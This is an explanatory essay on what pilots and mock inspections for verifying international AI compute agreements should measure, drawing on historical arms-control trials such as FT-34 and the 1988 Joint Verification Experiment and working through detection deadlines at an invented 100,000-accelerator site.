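# What a trial of AI verification should measure

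## What is an AI verification trial, and what is it meant to prepare for?

An AI verification trial is a pilot, mock inspection or joint exercise that tests methods of checking compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence before anyone depends on those methods. No international agreement yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have spent several years working out what one could require and how its parties could check each other's compliance. Some of their methods now exist as designs or laboratory set-ups. It is largely unknown how these would fare at a working data center against a government that wants to cheat, and a trial is a way to find out while mistakes still do little harm.

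### What an agreement might require

Proposals vary a lot in how much they would require. Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, is one of the more demanding. As summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, it would make chip factories, chip buyers and data centers register with the government and admit inspectors. Data centers that train AI would also have to publish the size of their training runs and be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an example of a narrower rule in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Before releasing a new model widely, developers would have to test whether it widens access to weapons of mass destruction.

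Nearly all of these proposals use a few technical terms. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centers. A cluster is a large group of accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job together. Training creates a model. The accelerators process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at each step. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. Most accelerators can do both training and inference, which is much of the difficulty, because someone walking through a data center can't see which one the chips are doing.

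Many proposals tie their rules to the amount of computation in a training run, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so a verifier has to check everything above it. Domestic rules already use compute thresholds to identify the most powerful models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that enforcing these rules relies on companies reporting their own training.

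Self-reporting is a weak basis for trust between rival states, because a state that secretly trains a better model while the others hold back may gain a great deal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore assume that well-resourced governments will try to evade the checks. The party whose site is inspected is the host (often called the "prover" in technical papers), and the party that does the checking is the verifier. The host also has reason to distrust the verifier, because its models, data and code are worth stealing and an inspector with unrestricted access to the building would be well placed to steal them. A usable method therefore has to catch a determined cheat and also protect an honest host's secrets, and a trial should test both.

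No trial of this sort can settle whether the rule was a good one. Baker and colleagues stress that even perfect proof that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations would not show whether the limit reduces the danger that led the parties to agree on it.

### An invented site

Suppose a host has declared a site with 100,000 accelerators. Each can perform 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak but sustains 40% of that in practice, a share called its utilisation. The agreement requires every party to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

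The whole site then performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. A training run using every accelerator would reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run using a fifth of the site would need about 145 days.

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular data center or draft treaty. Real accelerators differ in speed and utilisation. The size is realistic, though. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) requires its monitoring device to work at sites of around 100,000 accelerators and more.

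### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues' breakdown of verification gives the verifier three tasks. The first is to confirm declared uses. If the host of the invented site reports a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the verifier needs to confirm that the run happened as described and that the resulting model has the properties the agreement requires. The second is to find undeclared uses of declared clusters. For example, the host might report that all 100,000 accelerators spent five months answering customers' questions when a fifth of them were training a new model. The third is to find undeclared clusters, such as a second site that the host never mentioned or a large number of chips scattered over many small sites.

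Inspectors can learn a lot from a trial at a declared site about declared and undeclared uses of that site, but very little about hidden clusters, because sensors in one building don't detect chips in another. To find hidden clusters, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Few firms make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas covert data centers may be hard to spot, and several small ones can increasingly train a model together. Tracking chips requires a different kind of trial, one that uses shipping records and chip counts instead of power meters.

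To carry out these tasks, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the accelerators would make each chip keep trustworthy records of its activity for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, separate devices on the links between chips, would intercept the data that accelerators exchange, so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters would show roughly how much computing the chips did in total, and the verifier would check that the declared jobs are genuine and add up to that total.
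4. Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward staff who report a violation.
5. Interviews with staff might bring out a violation through inconsistent answers.
6. National intelligence agencies would look for violations by their usual means, from human sources to intercepted signals.

Each layer, once fully built, is meant to verify compliance without the others, so that a host who defeats one still faces the other five. But Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research has made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need far less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices the host needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

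Ordinary physical inspection does not fit neatly into this scheme. Inspectors could visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, and Scher and Thiergart think states could start doing so immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey, also rates inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The verifier also cannot learn from a chip count what the chips are doing between visits.

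### Four kinds of trial

People use "pilot" and "test" for rather different undertakings, and the differences decide how much a good result is worth.

In a laboratory test, researchers run known work on equipment they control and check whether an instrument gives the right answer. In a recent example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained a small model or ran inference. A statistical model of the permitted work then flagged any stretch of current that didn't match. On the test day, 188 periods of training between stretches of inference counted towards the result. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

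A laboratory test like this can establish that a physical signal exists, and it is very good at exposing how a method fails. When Kimpson mixed 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor could no longer detect one form of hidden training, and no alarm on honest work revealed the problem. He used one chip and one small model, so he could not learn how the method behaves across a building full of chips, each running much larger models. He also did not test an operator who adjusts his evasion to the detector, as one would expect a state to do.

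In a red-team exercise, a team plays the cheating host, learns how the method works and tries to beat it. If the team succeeds, the designers learn where the method is weak, but if it fails, they learn only that this team could not beat it with the time and money it had. If three graduate students fail over a summer, for example, that gives no assurance that an intelligence service would fail too.

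A mock inspection moves the trial to a working site, or a good imitation of one, under the rules that a real agreement would impose. The organisers can stage a seeded violation, a breach they keep from the inspectors, and see whether the inspectors find it. The exercise tests people and procedures as well as instruments. Someone has to escort the inspectors, decide which racks they may open, shut down equipment if necessary and settle disputes about odd readings. A mock inspection can measure how long this takes and what secrets it may give away, which a laboratory test cannot. Its weakness is that everyone knows it is an exercise, and a host who has volunteered is probably more helpful than one with something to hide.

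In a joint exercise, two or more states hold such an inspection together. This is the only kind of trial in which the parties really distrust each other. It can show whether each party will allow the others' equipment into its buildings, and whether they all draw the same conclusion from the same data. But no government is likely to reveal its best tricks for cheating or its best means of detection, so a joint exercise is probably a better test of whether the parties can work together than of how hard the method is to beat.

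### Working once and being ready

A demonstration shows that a method worked once. Showing that the method is ready for use requires knowing how often it misses a violation of a stated size, how often it flags a host that has done nothing wrong, and how precise both estimates are. Before relying on the method in an agreement, the parties would also want to know how long a result takes, what secrets the process leaks, and what it costs the host and the inspectors.

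Kimpson's result shows the gap. A single alarm in 8.8 hours gives only a very rough estimate of the alarm rate. If alarms arrive independently and at a steady pace, the usual 95% interval runs from about one alarm every 350 hours to about one every hour and a half. Either rate would be manageable for a verifier watching one chip, but a verifier watching 100,000 could not plan staffing from such an uncertain estimate. The 188 catches all involved training hidden by alternating it with inference, so they don't measure the miss rate for other ways of hiding it. These limits are not faults in the experiment, which tested whether the approach works at all.

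The same caution applies to the word "deployable". Inspectors can walk into a data center tomorrow and count chips, but a rating of technological readiness does not measure how often they would miscount or overlook a rack that someone had moved the night before.

These figures would be useful to have before a crisis. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that states that agreed on a pause now would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on each other through, for example, inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to run again. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his point is sound. A state that cannot tell training from inference at a distance has little choice but to ask for data centers to be shut down, which makes an agreement much harder to accept.

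### What had been tried by late 2026

Most of the activity was still in laboratories and on paper. Kimpson's rig was at Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, and he cites two other studies from 2026 that tried to recognise training from a chip's current or its built-in sensors. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is also building a pilot system for recomputation, in which a verifier reruns part of a declared computation and compares the results. Cankaya and colleagues have specified a gateway that would keep a tamper-evident record of all data entering and leaving a data center, but nobody has built it yet. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

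*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out a design for a complete system that combines network taps with recomputation. Cankaya presents it as a working draft, which he published so that people with more experience in policy, security or engineering would point out his mistakes. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, he describes the field as tiny and short of both talent and money.

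Estimates of how long the remaining work will take differ less than they first appear to. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that rules on data centers could be verified "within a few years", but only with a serious effort, which would include making special-purpose verification hardware and building a data center that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and red teaming among what is still missing.

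*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits and inspections of data centers as one phase of a longer plan modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The inspections would cover only the largest clusters and might involve only opening randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Even these limited inspections are a long-term goal in the plan.

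None of the works named here reports a joint trial between states, though two governments could have run one without disclosing it. The politics of 2026 made one unlikely. When Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared, the talks on AI that Washington and Beijing had agreed to at their May summit had yet to begin. In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* still described both governments as refusing to slow AI through regulation. Cankaya adds that mainland China has essentially no community of treaty verification researchers, so an American team would have trouble finding counterparts there.

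## What did earlier arms control trials measure, and what did they teach?

Governments have rehearsed arms inspections since the 1960s and ran into many of the problems an AI trial would face. The host had secrets to keep, and the inspectors often had to rely on instruments the host supplied. The best numbers come from a 1967 American test.

### Real and fake warheads, 1967

In the 1960s the United States offered to take 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of military use if the Soviet Union would give up 40,000. Each country would obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons with the other's inspectors present. Nobody knew whether the inspectors could tell real weapons from fakes, or how much they would learn about secret designs.

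The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the Department of Defense ran Field Test FT-34. The test was the culmination of a programme that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, began in 1963 to test whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible.

The final report, ACDA's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes a carefully designed experiment. Between June and October 1967, staff at four working weapons plants took apart 40 real weapons that were due for retirement, along with 32 fakes. The weapons came in four identical batches, each with ten real ones and eight fakes. The 26 inspectors were all Americans, mostly serving officers, and they worked in teams of two or four. They had to call each weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. ACDA varied how closely they could look:

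1. At the first level they could weigh and measure the outside of the weapon, with tape over its markings and access doors.
2. At the second they could also look through open doors and use a Geiger counter.
3. At the third they could also take photographs and use instruments that identify radioactive materials.
4. At the fourth they could also study X-ray plates of the inside.

There were four types of fake. The organisers expected the second, third and fourth levels of access to each expose one more type, and the remaining type to pass every check. Inspectors who performed as expected would therefore catch none of the fakes at the first level and three quarters at the fourth.

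| Access level | Fakes the organisers expected teams to spot | Fakes spotted | Real weapons called fake | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside only | 0% | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| 2. Open doors, Geiger counter | 25% | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| 3. Photographs, radiation instruments | 50% | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| 4. X-ray plates | 75% | 62% | 5% | 112 |

At the first level of access, the teams got 48% of their calls right. Someone who called every weapon real without looking would have got 56%, because ten of every eighteen weapons were real. ACDA concluded that many of the calls at this level were guesses. More access helped a lot, but it also revealed more secrets. Adding X-rays raised the detection rate for fakes by nine percentage points and nearly doubled the number of classified items on view. Doubling a team's size made much less difference than giving it better access.

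ACDA later gave the evidence on paper to specialists from the weapons laboratories. They made no mistakes when the material included full access to the dismantling, a level of access nobody had tried at the plants. Even then, some were only 99% sure the weapons would have exploded at full strength.

These detection rates depend on the fakes the organisers chose. The inspectors made 720 calls, but they saw only nine designs, four of them fake. The same inspectors would probably have scored higher if the organisers had left out the fake they expected to pass every check. The 62% therefore applies to these inspectors and this mix of fakes, not to X-ray inspection in general.

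#### Cheating in the host's laboratory

The inspectors did far worse at checking the uranium and plutonium from the weapons. They had to analyse samples in the host's laboratories, where staff secretly interfered with 187 of 504 sample operations. In one scheme, staff adjusted a mass spectrometer by remote control to show about 2% too much of the uranium isotope used in weapons. The inspectors caught seven of the 187 evasions, or 4%.

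Even that figure overstates the inspectors' ability, since they detected most of the evasions because of faulty equipment or careless staff. In one case a technician remarked in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of a machine the night before. When three professional scientists repeated the analyses, they caught none of the 12 evasions they faced. ACDA recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory they use. The same problem would arise at a data center if the verifier had to read power use from the host's own meters.

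#### Errors, time and effort

The inspectors also tried to check that the material leaving the plants weighed as much as the weapons that had gone in. Their worst discrepancy was 800 pounds, about 3% of the weight of a batch. But it equalled about 93% of the weight of the fissile material recovered from a batch, and fissile material is the part that matters for making new weapons.

A 3% error would matter less at the invented site, because it would correspond to 3,000 of the 100,000 accelerators, which would need about two years and eight months to perform 10^26 operations. A trial should therefore compare its measurement errors with the violation they could hide, because expressing an error as a percentage of the total can be misleading.

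FT-34 also recorded time and effort. Inspecting a weapon took 25 minutes on average. One group of teams cut its average from 26 minutes in the first batch to 16 in the second, so a trial with novices may overstate how long routine inspections take. The test took 43 person-years of work, including six from the host's plants and the specialists who counted exposed secrets.

#### Was it worth doing?

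Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, still considered the test of "doubtful value". They told their commissioners so in a memo, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), before the final report was ready. They had expected few surprises and felt that the results confirmed this. They also pointed out that, for this proposal, the government had already decided it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed uranium was transferred.

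The second objection is a good one. If the agreement is about kilograms of uranium, an undetected fake bomb does little harm, but a laboratory that can fool its visitors 96% of the time could ruin the agreement. Trial organisers therefore need to settle what counts as a violation before they decide what to score.

The first objection is weaker. ACDA found, for example, that inspectors could work out the dimensions of secret components from empty shipping containers that the plants treated as unclassified. One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of it revealed classified information. ACDA concluded that nobody can foresee every problem, and it wanted another full test before any foreign inspector arrived.

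The proposal never became a treaty, so nobody could compare FT-34 with real inspections. Aftergood calls the test "scarcely a footnote" in the history of nuclear weapons in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World in Negotiating*. The US government returned to the subject thirty years later in the Department of Energy's *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997). Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo wrote a history of such exercises in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), and complained that nobody had ever brought the experience together in one place.

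### Trial inspections at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best case for comparing rehearsals with practice because its inspections have been running since the late 1990s. While governments were still negotiating the treaty, Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) tried to estimate the staff, skills and money an inspectorate would need. These resources were the hardest part to estimate, and the study concluded that further progress would require trial inspections of existing facilities.

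Governments then held national trial inspections, mostly at plants on their own territory. Arms control had rarely involved private industry before. This part of the history is the closest to AI, since companies own most of the large data centers. British practice inspections at military sites in the same period helped shape managed access, which became part of the convention. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but may cover equipment or restrict where they go, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions.

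A national trial can measure working time and disruption quite well. It is much less informative about distrust, because inspectors who work for the host's own government have no reason to steal the host's secrets and little reason to suspect it of cheating.

The convention's later record supports the idea that inspectors can visit ordinary factories without crippling them. In *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Manley (2002) counted more than 1,200 inspections in over 50 countries during the first five years. Writing from inside the organisation that carries out the inspections, he called the system a resounding success, but he also listed unsolved problems, including company declarations and the approved list of inspection equipment. After ten years, openDemocracy put the total at more than 2,800 inspections, including over 1,100 at commercial chemical plants, and judged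 that they had not placed too great a burden on industry.

These counts don't show how many violations the inspectors missed. Nobody can calculate a miss rate for real inspections, even after decades of them, because nobody knows how many violations there were to find. Trial organisers can calculate one if they seed violations, because they know how many they seeded. This is a strong reason to seed violations even when the trial's main purpose is to practise procedures.

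### Two nuclear explosions, 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment involved two real rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred them from underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. *Test ban compliance*, in *Science*, explains that the negotiators had left verification to seismology, which estimates the size of a distant explosion from the shaking of the ground. The Reagan administration doubted that this was accurate enough and wanted to add CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the explosion site. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield.

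If a method is accurate to within a factor of 1.3, a reading of 150 kilotons would fit any true yield between about 115 and 195 kilotons. The verifier couldn't tell a legal test from one that was 30% over the limit.

The dispute over methods delayed ratification for years. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the dispute by experiment. Each country would set off one explosion at its own test site while both measured it. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. A US statement issued on the day of the first explosion said the purpose was to help the parties agree on effective verification for the treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

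On the day of the second explosion, the American government declared that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX, the method it had favoured all along (Reagan Library, 1988). It said the experiments should allow the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX. Probably no one could have analysed the Semipalatinsk data properly by then.

Two explosions are too few to tell us much about accuracy. They can show whether the two sides' instruments roughly agree, but instruments that agree may share the same error, and neither side had an independent way to know the true yield. In an AI trial, by contrast, the organisers can run a training job of known size and compare each instrument's reading with that size.

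The experiment succeeded as diplomacy, though. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol, which gave each side the right to use the cable method on tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in October. American instruments therefore never measured a Soviet explosion under the ratified treaty, so there is no record of routine use at the Soviet site to compare with the method's performance in 1988.

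### Exercises between invented countries

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead dismantlement in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had done so. They started with a single warhead out of many, which *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration* (Høibråten, 2011) describes as the task they considered easiest.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the main exercise, which took place in Norway in June 2009. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The planners built a mock weapon around a radioactive cobalt source to keep real secrets out of the exercise. The inspectors had to follow it through several days of dismantling without seeing anything that Torland considered sensitive.

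The inspectors used an information barrier, a device that measures radiation inside a sealed container and shows only a green or a red light. Green means the declared material is there. The device then deletes the measurement, so the inspectors learn only the result. Each of the two countries had built a prototype from a joint design, and both prototypes worked in the exercise.

That was a real but limited achievement. The host supplied all the equipment that the inspectors used in the secure area, and the exercise did not include checks for whether the host had tampered with it. FT-34 had shown forty years earlier how serious this problem can be. The countries partly addressed it by designing the barrier with replaceable modules that inspectors can examine, but the exercise did not test how reliable the barrier would be if the host tampered with it.

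#### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries swapped roles and tried again at a British nuclear weapons site. The planners told the British host team to put security first, to respond to requests but volunteer nothing, and to behave as if it had no experience of inspections. *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012) recounts that the Norwegian inspectors asked for maps and satellite positioning and got neither. The host limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes.

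The inspectors and the host then interpreted the time limit differently. The inspectors thought "the facility" meant the room with the weapon container, while the host meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing used up much of the time the inspectors had expected to spend inspecting. If an agreement for the invented site gave inspectors two hours "at the cluster", it would need to specify whether the time starts at the gate or at the first rack.

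The trial also had a failure that nobody had planned. The inspectors picked sample seals at random, and both sides were supposed to keep those seals in sight until staff attached them to the container, but at some points neither side could see them. In a real inspection, the host could have swapped the seals at those points, and the inspectors could not have ruled it out afterwards.

The Initiative concluded that a cooperative host could make inspections easier and raise confidence in the result. The time an AI pilot takes with a friendly company is therefore probably close to the shortest we should expect.

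Neither exercise could produce a detection rate. The planners of the 2009 exercise wanted to study cooperation, learn what makes each side inflexible, discuss confidence and try out equipment. The planners of the 2010 exercise counted it a success if it fully explored the effects of security. Norway and the United Kingdom were still publishing research in 2015, when they released *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), but no treaty has used their procedures, so here too there is no later record for comparison.

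Britain ran a similar exercise with the United States in 2010 and 2011. According to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016), two invented countries, Tachonia and Avalonia, negotiated which instruments to use and then the rules for using them before the inspectors visited. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from their review that the participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt. Since Britain and the United States are close allies, one would expect rivals to lose confidence faster.

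#### The search in Jordan, 2014

In its 2014 Integrated Field Exercise, the organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty faced a different problem, which was working out where to look. Its inspectors spent five weeks near the Dead Sea in Jordan, searching for signs of an underground nuclear explosion in another invented country. The treaty allows an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, so a team has to narrow its search before its most precise instruments are useful.

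An exercise like this can show whether a large team can get its equipment into the field and work together, but not how often the team would succeed, because a single search of a single scenario gives one result. Later experience can't provide a success rate either, since the treaty has not entered into force and nobody has carried out a real inspection under it.

In the table, a dash means that the works named here give no figure or finding for that quantity.

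| Trial | Detection | False alarms | Leakage | Host burden | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-34, 1967 | 3–62% of fakes; 4% of laboratory evasions | 5–15% of real weapons | 34–112 classified items | 6 person-years | 43 person-years in total | 25 minutes per weapon |
| Chemical trial inspections | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yields of two explosions, no detection rate | – | "Nonintrusive" by US account, no count | – | – | – |
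| UK–Norway, 2009 and 2010 | No detection rate | – | Barrier showed only red or green, no count | – | – | 75-minute limit per visit in 2010 |
| Jordan, 2014 | One search, no detection rate | – | – | – | – | Five weeks |

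## How large a violation must be found, and how quickly?

A 90% chance of detection means little without knowing how large the violation is and how soon the verifier has to find it. Suppose a monitoring method at the invented site catches nine hidden training runs in ten, but takes a year to do it. A host that used all 100,000 accelerators would have finished its run eleven months before the verifier found it. And if the organisers had tested the method only on runs that filled the whole site, nobody could infer from the 90% how well it would detect a run on 5,000 chips.

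The organisers need to decide before the trial starts how large a violation the method must find and how quickly. If they decide afterwards, they can probably pick a size and deadline that make the method look good.

### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with such targets for decades, starting from the "significant quantity". The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The amount allows for material lost in manufacturing.

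The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It pessimistically assumes that the state has already built every secret facility it needs, tested the processes and finished all the non-nuclear parts. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA says the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, and it sets timeliness goals that determine how often inspectors visit.

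| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

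For its accounting checks, the IAEA also chose a detection probability, either 90% ("high") or 20% ("low"). A complete target might be a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. If any one of those three numbers were missing, inspectors could meet the target while doing very little.

A state might take a significant quantity all at once, which the IAEA calls an abrupt diversion, or in small amounts over an accounting period, which it calls a protracted diversion. Inspectors can look for an abrupt diversion by checking the inventory between annual stocktakes. They can look for a protracted one by comparing what entered with what left during the whole period.

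Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, criticizes these numbers, which began in 1977 as provisional guidelines from an advisory group. He argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, which would put the plutonium figure near 1 kg. He accepts the conversion time of 7–10 days, partly because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a one-month detection goal is then too slow to catch a state before it finishes the conversion. He also thinks a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

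Cochran's criticism is a good reason not to treat the IAEA's figures as settled. It also supports copying the IAEA's practice of writing down its targets, since he could not otherwise have said what was wrong with them.

### From operations to chips and days

In an AI agreement, the significant quantity can be the compute threshold, and the conversion time can be the time a hidden cluster needs to reach it. Each accelerator at the invented site sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million accelerator-days. Dividing that by the number of hidden accelerators gives the length of the run in days.

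The last column of the table is calculated by counting back 60 days from the day the run reaches the threshold. The 60 days is an invented figure for the time the parties would need to respond to a finding.

| Share of site hidden | Accelerators | Days to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Days at 100% utilisation | Latest day for a finding, at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 29 | 12 | None |
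| A fifth | 20,000 | 145 | 58 | 85 |
| A tenth | 10,000 | 289 | 116 | 229 |
| A twentieth | 5,000 | 579 | 231 | 519 |

If the host uses the whole site, the run ends before a 60-day response could take effect, even if the verifier detects the run on the first day. This is Cochran's diplomatic problem again. The parties would have to agree in advance on a response they could carry out within days, such as temporarily pausing the cluster.

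The deadline also depends on how much of its chips' capacity the host uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for checking rules on large training runs, cautiously assumes that the host uses every operation the chips can perform. Real runs probably fall short of that, but if the verifier plans for 40% and the host reaches 60%, a run on a hidden tenth of the site finishes in 193 days instead of 289.

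The time a violation takes also depends on the starting point, just as conversion time depends on whether a state starts with metal or used fuel. Suppose the host secretly continues training a declared model that has already been trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The host needs only another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26, which a tenth of the site can perform in 58 days. The agreement should specify whether the declared and secret training count as one run, and a trial should include a case like this.

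A host that hides fewer chips gives the verifier more time but may leave a weaker trace. For random inspections of chips, Shavit calculates that the host gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors get more chances to check each one. But a power meter for the whole building could miss a twentieth of the load, which may be within its measurement error. Organisers should therefore plant both a short run on most of the site and a long run on a small part of it, to match abrupt and protracted diversion.

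#### Before or after the run ends?

Counting back from the threshold assumes that the verifier has to find the run before it reaches the threshold. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They want warning before a state gains any meaningful advantage from its violation.

Shavit's basic design is looser. In his worked examples, inspectors catch a run within 30 days of its end. The design guarantees a high chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because records from before the threshold don't prove a violation. He suggests that a verifier who wants earlier warning could look for runs of a fraction of the size. If the host at the invented site hid a tenth of the chips, inspectors looking for runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could first find one on day 145.

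The harm from finding a violation late depends on the rule. If the agreement bans training above the threshold, a late finding may be nearly useless. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that other states could not verify that the host had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, and that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The invented agreement only requires hosts to declare large runs, so a host caught late could still declare the run and submit to whatever checks apply, though it would have had the model to itself in the meantime.

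### Clocking a result

Time to result runs from the start of the violation to a finding the verifier can act on. The organisers of a trial start the violation themselves, so they can record the minute it begins. They should time five stages separately, because a single total would not show which stage to speed up.

1. Collection lasts from the first hidden training step until evidence of it reaches the verifier, including any wait for the next inspection. In Shavit's examples, each chip saves a copy of its part of the model about once every ten days, at random times, and inspectors then have to pick one of the right chips.
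2. Analysis lasts from the arrival of the data until there is a result. Time spent in a queue counts.
3. The alarm stage lasts from that result until a named official opens a case. In a laboratory a program can do this instantly, but at a working site somebody will first want to rule out a faulty sensor.
4. Clarification lasts from the first question to the host until its last answer. The organisers should log each side's delays separately, so that they can tell a slow host from a slow method.
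5. The finding stage lasts from the last answer until the people with authority record a decision.

The IAEA's inspectors already follow something like the later stages. When records don't match, they try to trace the discrepancy to an innocent cause. If it involves a significant quantity or more, they treat it as a possible anomaly, as they do a refusal of access. An AI trial needs a similar rule for refusals, or a host could use up the time allowed by not answering.

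Clarifying ambiguous evidence may take much more than a letter. Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome steps, from questions and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties. A mock inspection could rehearse and time at least the first three.

Fast instruments do little good if these later stages are slow. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database of news and other public sources that is updated twice a day, but the IAEA draws its conclusions about states roughly once a year. Kimpson's monitor had a median delay of three seconds, which covers only the time until a program raises an alarm about one chip.

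Suppose that collection at the invented site takes 30 days, analysis 10, the alarm stage 5, clarification 60 and the finding 45, for a total of 150 days. If the host hides a tenth of the site, the verifier has until day 229, so it can miss the run in two monthly checks and still finish in time if the third catches it. If the host hides a fifth, the verifier has until day 85. Even an instant alarm would be too late, because clarification and the finding alone take 105 days.

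The main result of a trial should be the share of seeded violations that led to a finding by the deadline, with those the inspectors never found counted as failures. The average time to a finding can be misleading because it leaves out missed violations, so inspectors who miss all the difficult cases may have a better average than if they had found them slowly. A month-long pilot can't follow a 289-day run from start to finish, so its organisers would have to time the stages separately and add them up, and they should report that they did this.

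### Why a fixed threshold ages

The discussion so far assumes that 10^26 FLOP is the amount that matters, but training computation may be a poor stand-in for danger. The IAEA could use the same significant quantities in 2022 as in 2001 because plutonium had not become more explosive. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of training computation, and they can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

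Treaty designers favor computation mostly because they can count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that advanced AI needs a lot of computation, in large facilities that outsiders can detect, while techniques for looking inside a model can't yet reliably verify its properties. This makes computation convenient to measure, but it doesn't answer the objection.

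#### How fast?

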